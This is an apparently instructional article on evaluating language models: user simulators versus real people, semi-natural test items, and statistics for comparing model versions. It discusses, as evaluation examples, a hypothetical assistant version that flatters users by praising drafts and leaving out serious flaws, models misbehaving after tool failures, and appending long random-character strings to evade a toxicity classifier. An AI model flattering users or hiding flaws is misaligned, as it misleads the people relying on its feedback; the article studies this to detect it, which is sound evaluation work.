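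*J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that the original still contains some invalid tasks despite corrections since its release, and that its way of combining scores overestimates some models. Petri's auditor also plays a user, but it tries to provoke misconduct, whereas the simulated customer in τ-bench only asks for help with an order or a booking.

### How a cooperative customer hides a fault

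In one retail task, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same delivered order. The shop allows only one exchange per order, and its rules require the agent to remind the customer to list every item before making the exchange. Suppose an agent always omits this reminder. The rules and the software's behaviour below come from τ-bench, but the two conversations are invented.

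| Step | Cooperative simulated customer | Vague, impatient person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Gives the order number, names both items and describes the replacements | Mentions only that the keyboard has the wrong switches |
| 2. Agent's proposal | Lists both replacements and asks for confirmation | Lists the new keyboard and asks for confirmation |
| 3. Customer's answer | Confirms both exchanges and the method of payment | Agrees in one word |
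| 4. Agent's action | Exchanges both items at once | Exchanges the keyboard, which changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested" |
| 5. Customer's next message | Thanks the agent and ends the conversation | Asks about the thermostat |
| 6. Result | The database is as expected, so the score is 1 | The software refuses a second exchange, so the score is 0 |

In both conversations, the agent fails at step 2 to ask whether the customer wants to exchange anything else. This does no harm in the first conversation because the customer has already volunteered the answer. If the simulated customer always did so at the start, a hundred runs would all succeed without revealing the agent's mistake.

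Simulators aren't always this helpful. In Yao and colleagues' published transcript of this task, the simulated customer mentioned "a couple of exchanges" but approved an exchange of only one item, and the agent, GPT-4o, failed the task. How often a simulator exposes such a fault depends on how much it reveals at the start and how closely it checks the agent's proposals.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

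Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulators with people directly in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task, and had 31 models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

| Measure | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
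| Messages with polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages with uncertain wording | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Share of the customer's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% (GPT-5-mini, 50 tasks) |

The simulators tended to give more information up front. In one task, when the agent asked for identification, a person typed only a name and postcode, while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and added that it didn't have the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person took eight. Simulators also pushed back less. When the agent opened the wrong reservation, a person bluntly repeated that it was wrong, whereas GPT-4o apologised and let the agent add bags to that reservation. Examples like this are better evidence about reactions to mistakes than the figures for switching approach, which come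 from matching words in all messages, whether or not the agent had just made an error.

To summarise such differences, Zhou and colleagues calculated a similarity for each measure. If M is the simulator's value and H is the human value, it is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o's politeness would score 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. The overall index averages four groups of such measures together with agreement on agent success and on ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

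The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. A developer who used the simulator with the highest success rate would have recorded about two fifths fewer failures than with people.

Simulators' ratings were also mostly higher than people's. When GPT-5.1 and people rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1 scored the agent 1.11 points higher for seeming human, on a three-point scale, and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again, on a five-point scale. But it scored the agent slightly lower on whether it had completed the task.

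People often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic score too. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those that scored 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either verdict can be wrong. A customer can't see the database and may not notice that the agent entered the wrong item, while the software may reject an acceptable solution its authors didn't foresee.

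The human conversations may be more cooperative than real ones. Zhou and colleagues kept only those that a GPT-5 judge accepted as good role-play. In a check of 51 conversations, the judge rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject terse or careless people, the true gap between simulated and real users is larger. People also have less reason to lose patience over an invented air purifier than over one they have paid for.

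### The same tasks in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulator. The agent's success on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the variation between runs puts a 95% interval of very roughly 1 to 17 points around the difference of almost 9 points. An agent's score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also names the simulator.

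They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do 18 of the tasks. GPT-4o had already attempted each task five times with a simulated customer, and they chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. This selection made the average success rate with the simulator 50%. With people in the United States, it was 45.2%.

The simulator underestimated the agent's success rate with people on the hardest tasks (0% in simulation, 30.8% with people) and overestimated it on moderate tasks (60% in simulation, 39.0% with people).

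How the researchers chose the tasks probably explains part of the error on the hardest ones. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time would still fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵), so some of these tasks may have been easier with the simulator than they looked. Fresh simulated runs would have made the comparison fairer. This kind of bad luck doesn't explain the overestimate on moderate tasks, but that result comes from only three tasks.

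To measure how well the simulator matched each group of people, Seshadri and colleagues averaged the absolute gap between human and simulated success over the six difficulty levels, giving more weight to levels with more human conversations. These are the results for people aged 18 to 34:

| Group | Average gap, points | Agent success, % |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2 |
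| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7 |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2 |
| African American English | 18.9 | 41.0 |

The evidence is strongest for speakers of African American English. Across all ages, the agent succeeded with them 39.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English, and the average gap was 20.3 points, compared with 11.7. The difference in success remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. Dialect may not be the only cause, because all the participants in one group were Black and all those in the other were white.

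It is less certain that the simulator fits Indian speakers worse. A gap can't be negative, so chance variation raises the average gap. With about 40 people per group doing four tasks each, even a perfect simulator would show an average gap of roughly 5 points. Still, if the agent's true success rates with two groups differ by 11 points, a single simulated rate must be wrong by at least 5.5 points for one of them.

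The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. They blamed the user alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. A developer who studied only simulated failures would see too few of the misunderstandings that arise with real customers. The developer might still need to fix some of these, since a better agent could have asked the vague customer about the thermostat.

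### Can a better simulator close the gap?

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person can make it more realistic in some ways and less in others. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and push back, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

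Seshadri and colleagues also got mixed results. Limiting the simulator's politeness improved the fit for speakers of African American English and for people in India and Kenya, but made it worse for speakers of Standard American English and people in Nigeria. Giving the simulator an Indian name and city reduced the gap for India by 7.9 points, while a Kenyan name and city increased the gap for Kenya by 8.6.

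Using a more capable model doesn't reliably help either. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was not much better at imitating particular users than a small base model, though training a model specifically to pass for a user did help.

Researchers have also trained simulators on real conversations. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work in which such simulators substantially lowered assistants' scores, and takes this as a sign that cooperative simulators had hidden the assistants' weaknesses. That may be true, but Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that unrealistic behaviour by the simulators could also lower scores. Their agent also did worse with four specialised simulators than with people. One of these, UserLM-8B, included nearly twice as many names, numbers and codes per message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself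 as the customer-service agent. A lower success rate doesn't show whether an agent failed because its customer was realistically difficult or because its customer made no sense.

### Comparing agents with one fixed partner

A simulator's main advantage is that a tester can give every agent the same customer, as many times as necessary. In 2024, a retail conversation cost Yao and colleagues about 61 cents for both models. Repeating it let them measure consistency, using the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If it succeeded in c of n recorded attempts, the estimate is

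pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent with six successes in eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time in one attempt and less than 25% of the time in all of eight. With eight different people as customers, the agent's inconsistency would be hard to separate from the differences between them.

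A fixed partner doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, though. With the cooperative customer, an agent that forgets the reminder would score the same as one that remembers it. Neither human comparison tested whether simulators rank agents correctly, because each gave its participants only one agent.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, compared simulated and real users of nine agents that make things such as web apps and logos. They ranked the agents by how satisfied simulated users seemed, and again by how satisfied real users had seemed in other sessions. The ranking from the best of six simulators matched the real one on the order of 30 of the 36 pairs of agents (Kendall's τ = 0.67). The simulator whose behaviour across sessions was most like real users' matched on only 26 pairs (τ = 0.44).

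In one of their examples, a simulated user asked two agents for a logo and banner. One delivered image files and the other only prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". Such a conversation might sound natural enough to get a high realism win rate and still be useless for ranking the two agents.

Simulated conversations are enough to support a claim that agent A did better than agent B with a named simulator. A claim that customers will prefer A, or that it will solve 78% of their problems, needs evidence from people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold.

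The size of that set depends on the claim. By the formula used earlier for benchmark scores, about 160 independent conversations with people and as many with a simulator would normally be enough to detect a 14-point gap in success rates, such as 63.6% versus 77.8%. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 1,300 of each. The people also need to resemble the intended customers, and a claim about several groups requires enough conversations from each, because an average can hide a group that the agent serves much worse.

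## How can natural and synthetic material be combined in one test item?

Ideally, a semi-natural probe lets the tester change one feature at a time in text that resembles what the model will encounter in use. But combining natural and synthetic material can also cause problems, such as a real phrase in a sentence that nobody would write.

| Construction | What stays natural | What the tester controls |
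|---|---|---|
| Real phrases in a fixed frame | The phrases | The rest of the sentence |
| Real requests with a new topic | The form of the request, including its spelling | The topic and the attitude towards it |
| Real conversations in a simulated environment | The conversation so far | The model that continues it and the results of its tools |
| Machine-written items with a natural source | The source document, or a few words of real text | The questions or templates made from it |

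### Real phrases in a fixed frame

Dankers and colleagues tested whether a translation system changes its translation of a phrase when something unrelated nearby changes. They trained English-to-Dutch systems on up to 69 million pairs of sentences, then ran the same tests on synthetic, semi-natural and natural sentences. They made the semi-natural ones as follows:

1. They took 100,000 English sentences from translation corpora and used software to analyse their grammar.
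2. From the most frequent complex structures, they chose eight varied ones by hand.
3. They searched for real phrases with those structures and put them into ten frames, such as "Did the teacher hear about ...?"
4. They changed one noun in the frame, for example from "teacher" to "lawyer", and compared the two translations.

The score is consistency, the share of pairs in which the translation stays the same apart from the expected change. In a second test, the researchers joined two sentences with "and", changed the first, and checked the translation of the second. A third test swapped British and American synonyms. These are the results for the systems with the most training data:

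| What changed | Synthetic | Semi-natural | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| A noun in the subject | 84% | 64% | Not tested |
| A noun in the sentence before "and" | 92% | 76% | 72% |
| The whole sentence before "and" | 82% | 49% | 47% |
| A British word to its American synonym, or the reverse | 76% | 62% | 63% |

The semi-natural scores are within four points of the natural ones, while the synthetic scores are at least 13 points higher. For these tests, real phrases in a fixed frame were a good substitute for real sentences.

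Sentence length may explain part of the gap between synthetic and natural scores. If each word independently had a 98% chance of keeping its translation, a nine-word sentence would stay the same 83% of the time and a sixteen-word sentence 72%. In the test of pairs joined with "and", the researchers matched the natural sentences to the semi-natural ones in length and word frequency, but the synthetic sentences were shorter.

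A change in translation isn't always a mistake. Dankers and colleagues examined 900 inconsistent pairs of translations by hand. In the tests that changed a noun or a neighbouring sentence, 40% of the changes involved an error in one translation, and 38% were rephrasings that were no better or worse than the original.

Semi-natural sentences were a poorer substitute for natural ones in a test of how often idioms were translated word for word. For "follow suit", the rate of literal translation peaked during training at 100% in synthetic sentences, 97% in semi-natural ones and 65% in natural ones. Most idioms showed a similar pattern, but "from scratch" showed the opposite.

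The way the researchers inserted the idioms probably explains this. They used one clause for each idiom and attached it to a person in the sentence, as in "the king that said 'I knew the formula by heart'". The synthetic and semi-natural sentences therefore had the same words beside the idiom, while the natural sentences had varied contexts. Real phrases elsewhere in the sentence made little difference. Testers who use this method should keep the text around the feature under test natural and draw it from more than one source.

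Fixed frames can also produce absurd sentences. In one of the published examples, a child reads an article about a criterion for price stability.

### Real requests with a new topic

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) did the reverse and kept the frame from real requests but replaced the content, to test whether models take sides when people ask for help writing about political issues. Earlier tests mostly used multiple-choice questions, which few users ask and which models often answer differently from open-ended requests.

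They began with the opening messages of 1.77 million conversations from five collections, including WildChat. Language and keyword filters left about 408,000. GPT-4 then selected 32,100 that concerned political issues. Its labels had matched human labels on 94.7% of a sample of 1,000.

The researchers extracted topics and templates from these messages separately. For the topics, software grouped similar messages, and the researchers discarded groups that were spam, very toxic or not about an issue. They named one issue for each of the remaining 212 groups. For the templates, GPT-4 picked out 8,700 requests for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the topic of each request with a blank and removed any slant, but kept the original spelling and punctuation. This gave 3,916 different templates. Combining each template with each issue in three framings (neutral, positive and negative)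 makes 2,490,576 prompts.

Here is one item from start to finish:

1. A user wrote, "write me a positive poeem about trump getting indicted using the line fat donald".
2. An annotator turned this into "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]". The misspelling stayed, while the topic, the word "positive" and the requested line went.
3. Filling the blank with "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad" gives three prompts that differ only in framing.
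4. The model under test writes five poems for each prompt.
5. Another model, Llama-3.1-70B, labels each poem from 1 (only positive about capitalism) to 5 (only negative), or as a refusal.
6. The tester repeats this with other templates. Röttger and colleagues used 1,000 of them, which gives 5,000 texts about capitalism in each framing.

The researchers counted a model as having a clear stance on an issue if at least half of its texts had the same label. Because "only positive" and "mostly positive" were separate labels, a model with 30% of its texts in each would have no clear stance, even though 60% leaned the same way. The labelling model was also better at identifying a text's direction than its degree. On 500 texts labelled by people, its macro F1 (a score that averages performance over the categories, with a maximum of 1) was 0.77, rising to 0.88 when the researchers merged "only" with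 "mostly".

The eight models tested date from 2024, so the results are now historical. With the neutral framing, every model's responses showed a clear stance on at least 156 of the 212 issues. GPT-4o-mini's responses showed one on 180 issues, and that stance was neutral on 69 and leaned one way on 111. Some of those leanings are what most people would want, since 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, but the model also wrote favourably about contested subjects such as gender-inclusive language.

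Asking for a particular slant usually worked. GPT-4o-mini was consistently positive on 167 issues with the positive framing and consistently negative on 197 with the negative one. On 77 of the 167 and 86 of the 197, it typically added a brief, unrequested mention of the other side. The models behaved very similarly overall, differing most on Chinese politics, where Qwen, a Chinese model, was less critical than the others.

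The researchers compared the largest model of each family with American voters on 20 issues, using answers the voters had given on a website. On a scale from -1 (all against) to 1 (all in favour), the models differed from Democratic voters by about 0.3 on average and from Republican voters by about 0.8. The finding that the models were closer to Democratic voters is easier to trust than the size of these gaps, because the voters were volunteers and disagreement among many people differs from variation across repeated texts by one model.

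The templates and topics both come from real requests, but many of the combinations do not. For example, the full set pairs a template asking for a "very bad and chaotic rap" with every issue, including the Holocaust, though people who want such a rap probably choose other subjects. Each distinct template also counts once, however many users wrote it. The results therefore show a model's stance across many ways of asking, not how many of the texts it writes for real users are slanted.

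### Real coding sessions with simulated tools

Deployment simulation on chat traffic often needs little besides the text of the conversation. Simulating a coding agent is harder, because it may call tools hundreds of times in a session, and the results depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead would be unsafe, because it could do the damage that the developer wants to predict.

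Williams and colleagues kept the real sessions and simulated the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4. They replayed these sessions with GPT-5.5 as the agent and used GPT-5.4 to simulate the results of GPT-5.5's tool calls.

The simulator had four aids. The examples below are invented. In each, a user has asked the agent to repair a program that fails a test.

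| Aid | How it helps |
|---|---|
| The original session | The agent repeats a command from the original session, and the simulator returns the recorded result, even if that was a temporary connection failure |
| The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container | The agent runs the test on its own repair, and the simulator executes the command and returns the real output |
| A searchable database of tool calls and results from other sessions | The agent uses a tool that the original session never used, and the simulator looks up what its results normally look like |
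| Read-only access to network services | The agent asks whether a build has finished, and the simulator checks what the service would probably have returned |

Reproducing old failures matters because, according to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. A simulator whose tools always worked would remove some of the most interesting situations.

To measure the realism win rate, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge the shared beginning of a session, followed by the real and simulated continuations in random order. The rate was 11.6% without the aids and 49.5% with all four, which is close to parity. Each aid the researchers tested seemed to help on its own, and the benefits seemed to add up.

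Like other realism win rates, this one depends on the judge. The same model served as simulator and judge. The researchers improved the prompts for both over eight rounds, alternately making the simulations more convincing and the judge more discerning.

An average over mostly ordinary sessions could also hide poor simulation of rare, serious actions. If an agent deletes data from a cloud service, a simulator with read-only access has to invent what happens next. The original session is least useful when the new model acts very differently from the old one, which is when a new kind of misbehaviour might appear.

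The researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, as they had with chat traffic, to isolate errors caused by the simulation. The rates of misbehaviour in the replays were similar to those in the real sessions. This supports using the method for the traffic they sampled, which was limited to employee sessions for which OpenAI still had the complete code.

### Questions written from documents

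A company that wants to test models on its own subject may have plenty of documents but no exam questions. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had models write the questions from the documents. The method splits a document at its section headings and asks a model to list the topics in each section. For each topic, the model writes a question, the correct answer and a justification, which is meant to discourage wrong answers. The models being tested are given the question but not the document, so a model can write questions that it would struggle to answer itself without the text.

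To validate the method, Majurski and Matuszek took passages from 12 datasets that already had questions written by people. They tested 13 models on the human questions and on new ones written by a mixture of five models. The two sets ranked the models similarly when the questions were multiple-choice (a correlation of 0.91), but less so when they were open-ended (0.61). This drop is hard to reconcile with their claim that the findings don't depend on the format.

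The human questions were also altered. Many made sense only beside their passage, such as "What day was the game played on?", so Llama 4 Maverick rewrote them to stand alone and added wrong options. Maverick's own multiple-choice questions then agreed best with the human ones. Its role in the rewriting may have contributed to this, but using two other models for the rewriting made little difference.

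The correlation between models' accuracy on the synthetic questions and on the human ones depended heavily on which model wrote the synthetic questions. It was 0.82 for multiple-choice questions by Llama 4 Maverick, but 0.28 for questions by gpt-4.1-mini, because nearly every model got nearly all of those right. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that very long questions give too much help. For example, one question about the year the French navy defended the fortress of Louisbourg also mentions the island it stood on and the sea route it protected. A model that couldn't answer from the fortress's name alone might still work out the year from the other details.

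The questions can also be wrong. The researchers checked 120 questions that a model had written from textbooks and found 111 completely accurate, an error rate of 7.5%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 14%. If 7.5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 92.5%, so the test can't separate models near the top.

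Only 104 of the 120 were fully supported by the source text. One answer was rejected for saying that chromium oxide protects stainless steel, because the textbook mentioned only "an oxide layer". The answer is chemically correct, so a tester needs to decide in advance whether correct details missing from the source count as errors.

### From machine-written sentences to templates

Testers can also use machine-written text to find out which templates they need. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *SYNTHEVAL*, tested small programs that classify a sentence as positive or negative. Two of these, built on the older models RoBERTa and DistilBERT, scored 92.4% and 91.0% on a standard benchmark. The search for their weaknesses had three steps:

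1. The researchers took five words from each of 100,000 sentences in film reviews and had Llama 2 continue them.
2. Llama 2 and the classifier each judged the new sentences, and the researchers kept the 10,000 on which the two disagreed most. They did not need correct labels at this stage.
3. People looked for patterns in these sentences and wrote templates for which the correct label was known.

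One template was "I thought this [noun] was [negative adjective]. I was wrong." The correct label is positive, but RoBERTa assigned it only 10% of the time and DistilBERT 3%. The models' high benchmark scores did not reveal this nearly complete failure. The test retains little natural material, so the result can't be used to predict either classifier's error rate on real reviews.

Each step can also miss failures or introduce artificial ones. If Llama 2 made the same mistake as the classifier on a sentence, the search would miss it. The people who read the sentences found that irony and similes also caused errors, but couldn't turn them into templates. The final set therefore favours failures triggered by fixed wording.

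Llama 2, the generator, sometimes ended a sentence with random characters, so Zhao and colleagues added 60 to 70 such characters to hateful statements to test toxicity detection. RoBERTa's accuracy was 100% on the plain statements and still 100% with ten random characters added, but it fell to 6% with 60 to 70. Someone trying to evade a filter might add a long string of nonsense, but ordinary users rarely would.

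### Checking a combined item

Testers can check the effect of their edits by also running the unedited originals. For *IssueBench*, they could compare 200 of the original requests with their templates, filled in with the original topic and attitude. Any consistent difference would come from the students' other edits. Replacing only the topic would then show the effect of that change.

Suppose that the first comparison changes the model's stance in 42 of the 200 pairs, making 30 texts more positive and 12 more negative. McNemar's test, which is designed for pairs like these, gives

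(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 7.7.

If the edits had no overall effect, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, so the tester should conclude that editing made the texts more positive. With 21 changes in each direction, the value would be 0 and the average would be safe to use, but the edits would still have altered a fifth of the individual results.

People should also judge whether the items are plausible, by reading original and edited items in mixed order, without labels, and marking any that a real user would be unlikely to write. The tester can then recalculate the score without the marked items. If a model's apparent bias came mostly from implausible items, such as chaotic raps about genocide, the new score would show this. Plausibility matters less when the test isolates a grammatical rule, because even nonsense sentences can be useful for that.

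Finally, testers should vary the frame as well as the word in the slot, because even thousands of different nouns in one frame would not reveal the effects of changing the frame itself. Zhao and colleagues found that DistilBERT correctly classified sentences like "I can't find anything awful to say about this book" 6% of the time. Changing "can't" to "don't" raised this to 38%. In sentences that praised something and then took it back, moving "I was wrong" from the end to the beginning cut RoBERTa's accuracy from 57% to 11%.

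Items that share a frame also carry less information than their number suggests. If a test has k frames with m items each, it is worth about

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent items, where ρ measures how alike the results within a frame are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different frames) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.3, ten frames with 500 items each are worth only about 33 independent items. A thousand frames with five items each are worth about 2,300, though both tests have 5,000 items and cost about the same to run.

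## How should a test suite divide the work between the two?

A team comparing two versions of a model or product should first write down the claim it wants to make, because a probe that settles one kind of claim may be useless for another.

In a hypothetical example, a company's assistant comments on drafts such as job applications and speeches. Each reply has a summary, a list of problems and a suggested revision, which the website shows in separate boxes. The company wants to replace version A with version B. Both pass every format check, but the team doesn't yet know that B flatters people more. When a draft has a serious flaw, such as a job application addressed to the wrong firm, B is more likely to praise the draft and leave out the flaw.

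| Claim | In this case | Suitable probe |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | B can praise a draft and leave out a serious flaw | Any prompt, natural or synthetic, that produces a clear example |
| Caused by X | B does this because the user has praised the draft | Synthetic variants that differ only in X |
| How common | B does this in 3% of its replies to users | A random sample of recent requests |
| Changed | B does this more often than A | Both versions on the same random sample |

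The format checks don't support any of these claims, but the team should keep them. A program can run them on every reply using almost no compute, and a reply without a list of problems would leave an empty box on the website.

### Finding the fault and isolating its cause

The team starts with natural text because it doesn't yet know what to look for. It draws 1,000 recent requests at random and has both versions reply to each. Readers see each pair of replies in random order, without knowing which version wrote which, and describe any difference that might matter. A model can do the first reading. The search is then easy to extend because, as OpenAI points out, simulating more traffic takes computation rather than the manual work of building more tests. Several readers notice that the problems B lists are often trivial.

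The team guesses that B flatters people about their own work. To test this, it takes 200 real drafts, plants a serious flaw in each, and sends every draft with four different messages. These invented figures are the percentages of replies that leave out the flaw:

| Message sent with the draft | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague wrote it | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| The user wrote it | 6.0% | 7.0% |
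| A colleague wrote it, and the user thinks it's great | 6.5% | 21.0% |
| The user wrote it and thinks it's great | 7.0% | 22.0% |

The guess was wrong. Who wrote the draft hardly matters, but praise from the user raises B's rate by about 15 points and A's by no more than one. This might not have shown up in natural requests, because people who praise a draft usually wrote it.

The cause may also lie in the product. If B has both a new model and new standing instructions, the team can run the new model with the old instructions and the old model with the new ones. Whenever Anthropic changes Claude Code's standing instructions, it now removes lines one at a time to test their effects and runs a broad set of evaluations on each model separately.

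The synthetic rates don't show how often users will encounter the fault. If a third of real drafts have a serious flaw and a fifth of users praise their drafts, the table's figures for users' own drafts imply rates of about 2.1% for A and 3.3% for B. But those shares are guesses, and planted flaws may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The team therefore needs to confirm the result on fresh natural requests rather than the first 1,000, which would probably exaggerate the difference because the team chose to pursue flattery after seeing it there.

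OpenAI describes a similar cycle in its account of safeguards for long-running models. It built adversarial evaluations from failures it had observed during internal use, and reports that improving on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. It also rebuilt its monitoring and worked on the model's alignment, so the evaluations may account for only part of the improvement.

### How many replies does the comparison need?

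Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of telling a 2% rate from a 3% rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With a separate term for each rate, the formula used earlier for benchmark scores gives the number of independent replies needed from each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800.

With only 500 replies from each version, the team would expect about 10 faults from A and 15 from B, and would have a 17% chance of detecting the difference.

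Giving both versions the same requests can reduce the number needed. If 1% of requests produce the fault in both versions, 1% in A only and 2% in B only, about 2,350 requests are enough. The shared faults cancel out, leaving less random variation in the difference between the two fault rates.

Since the team doesn't know the overlap in advance, it uses 3,800 fresh requests. It finds the fault in 76 of A's replies (2.0%) and 118 of B's (3.1%). Even if it ignores the pairing, the team gets a 95% interval of 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points for the increase.

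If both versions had shown 76 faults, the interval would have been about 0.6 points either side of zero. The team could then have ruled out a larger increase, but not a smaller change. It should decide before the test how large an increase would be unacceptable.

### Correcting a sample of risky requests

Some flattery is more serious. Imagine that 1% of requests concern a drastic step, such as a letter of resignation, and that B urges the user to send the draft at once in 5% of these cases. In the other 99% of requests, it gives similarly harmful encouragement 0.01% of the time. The true rate across all traffic is

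0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.01% = 0.0599%, or about 0.06%.

A random sample of 10,000 replies would contain only about six failures. To see more, the team takes half its sample from the risky requests. It then has to weight each reply by its group's share of real traffic divided by that group's share of the sample.

| | Risky requests | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in the sample | 5,000 | 5,000 |
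| Expected failures | 250 | 0.5 |
| Weight of each reply | 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 | 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 |
| Weighted failures | 5.00 | 0.99 |

Without weights, the sample gives 250.5 failures in 10,000 replies, or 2.5%, about 42 times the true rate. With weights, it gives 5.99 in 10,000, the true rate of 0.06%.

The weighted estimate is also more precise than one from a random sample of the same size, with a standard error of about 0.014 percentage points compared with 0.024. Taking about 18% of the sample from the risky requests, instead of half, would reduce the standard error to 0.012 points. The even split is less precise because one failure among the other requests counts 99 times as much as one among the risky requests, and moves the estimate by a third of the true rate.

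The team must classify requests as risky before it sees the replies, and measure the risky requests' share of traffic on a random sample. If the true share were 2% instead of 1%, the real failure rate would be 0.11%, but the weights above would still give 0.06%.

Classifiers can help find such requests. OpenAI describes LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) as a way to make safety evaluation more efficient by combining logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify high-value data. A logistic classifier estimates the probability that an item belongs to a category. A team that selects requests this way needs to record each one's chance of selection to estimate a rate by weighting.

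When nobody knows those chances, a team can forecast a new model's fault rates by comparing earlier models' test scores with their fault rates in use. Williams and colleagues did this with scores on the Challenging Prompts. For each kind of fault, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of earlier models' scores and rates in use, then used it to forecast GPT-5.4's rate from its score. This assumes that the relationship will hold for the new model.

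Weighting can also help when a single prompt rarely produces a harmful reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes importance sampling for this. A tester draws replies from an altered distribution in which failures are more common, then weights each reply by the ratio of its probability under the original distribution to its probability under the altered one.

### Keeping the comparison stable

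Before the confirmation test, the team should freeze the grader's model, prompt and threshold for counting a fault. If the grader's model later becomes unavailable, the team can have a new grader mark the stored replies from both versions, so that a stricter grader doesn't make the newer version look worse. People should also check a sample of the grader's decisions, including replies it passed, because a grader that rates replies too generously may miss flattery.

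An unchanged control run is just as important. Suppose the company measured A's flattery rate as 1.4% in spring and now measures B's as 3.1%. Flattery would seem to have more than doubled. But when the team reruns A alongside B, with the same software and requests, A's rate is 2.0%, so more than a third of the apparent increase came from changes in the test. The team can also run A against itself. If two runs of the same version often differ significantly, something is wrong with the procedure.

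*You've Changed* (2025) proposes detecting changes in a model from features of the text it writes. It warns that a model can change while a tester is still collecting replies, which would mix two models in one sample. To guard against this, the team can alternate requests between A and B and record the time of each reply.

The natural sample also needs refreshing. Williams and colleagues note that requests from a long period may cover more uses and even out seasonal changes, while recent ones are closer to current use. The company's users might mostly want help with job applications in one month and wedding speeches in another. The company can keep one fixed set to follow long-term trends and draw a new set for each release. If it runs the old and new versions of the assistant on both sets, it won't confuse a change in users' requests with a change in the assistant.

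### Tests on the live product

The earlier faults in Claude Code are a reason to test the product as users receive it. Anthropic plans to have more of its staff use the exact public build. For any change that might reduce the model's intelligence, it is adding broader evaluations, gradual rollouts and soak periods, which leave time for problems to appear before a wider release.

Anthropic also later ran its automated code review on the change that had repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This was one bug that the company already knew about, so the result doesn't show how many unknown bugs the review would find.

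The invented company could give B to a random 5% of its users. If the assistant writes 50,000 replies a day, B would write 2,500 of them and reach 3,800 in less than two days. The team should compare these with A's replies to another random group over the same days. The team needs more than 3,800 replies if each user sends several similar requests, and more time if a fault appears only when people return to an old draft. The format checks should run on live replies too, since a server may produce broken output that never occurred in the test environment.

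User reports can reveal faults that no one thought to test for, but they are a poor guide to how often those faults occur. Users may also fail to report flattery, because people rarely complain about praise and, in OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, may even prefer it. Still, if even one user reports sending an application to the wrong firm, the team should replay that request several times with both versions, then write variants to find out what triggers the fault.

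### Has a rented model changed?

If the company rents its model through an API, the provider could change the model without telling anyone. Several published methods look for such changes by sending the same prompts at intervals and comparing the outputs. Their prompts range from passages of Wikipedia to a single letter.

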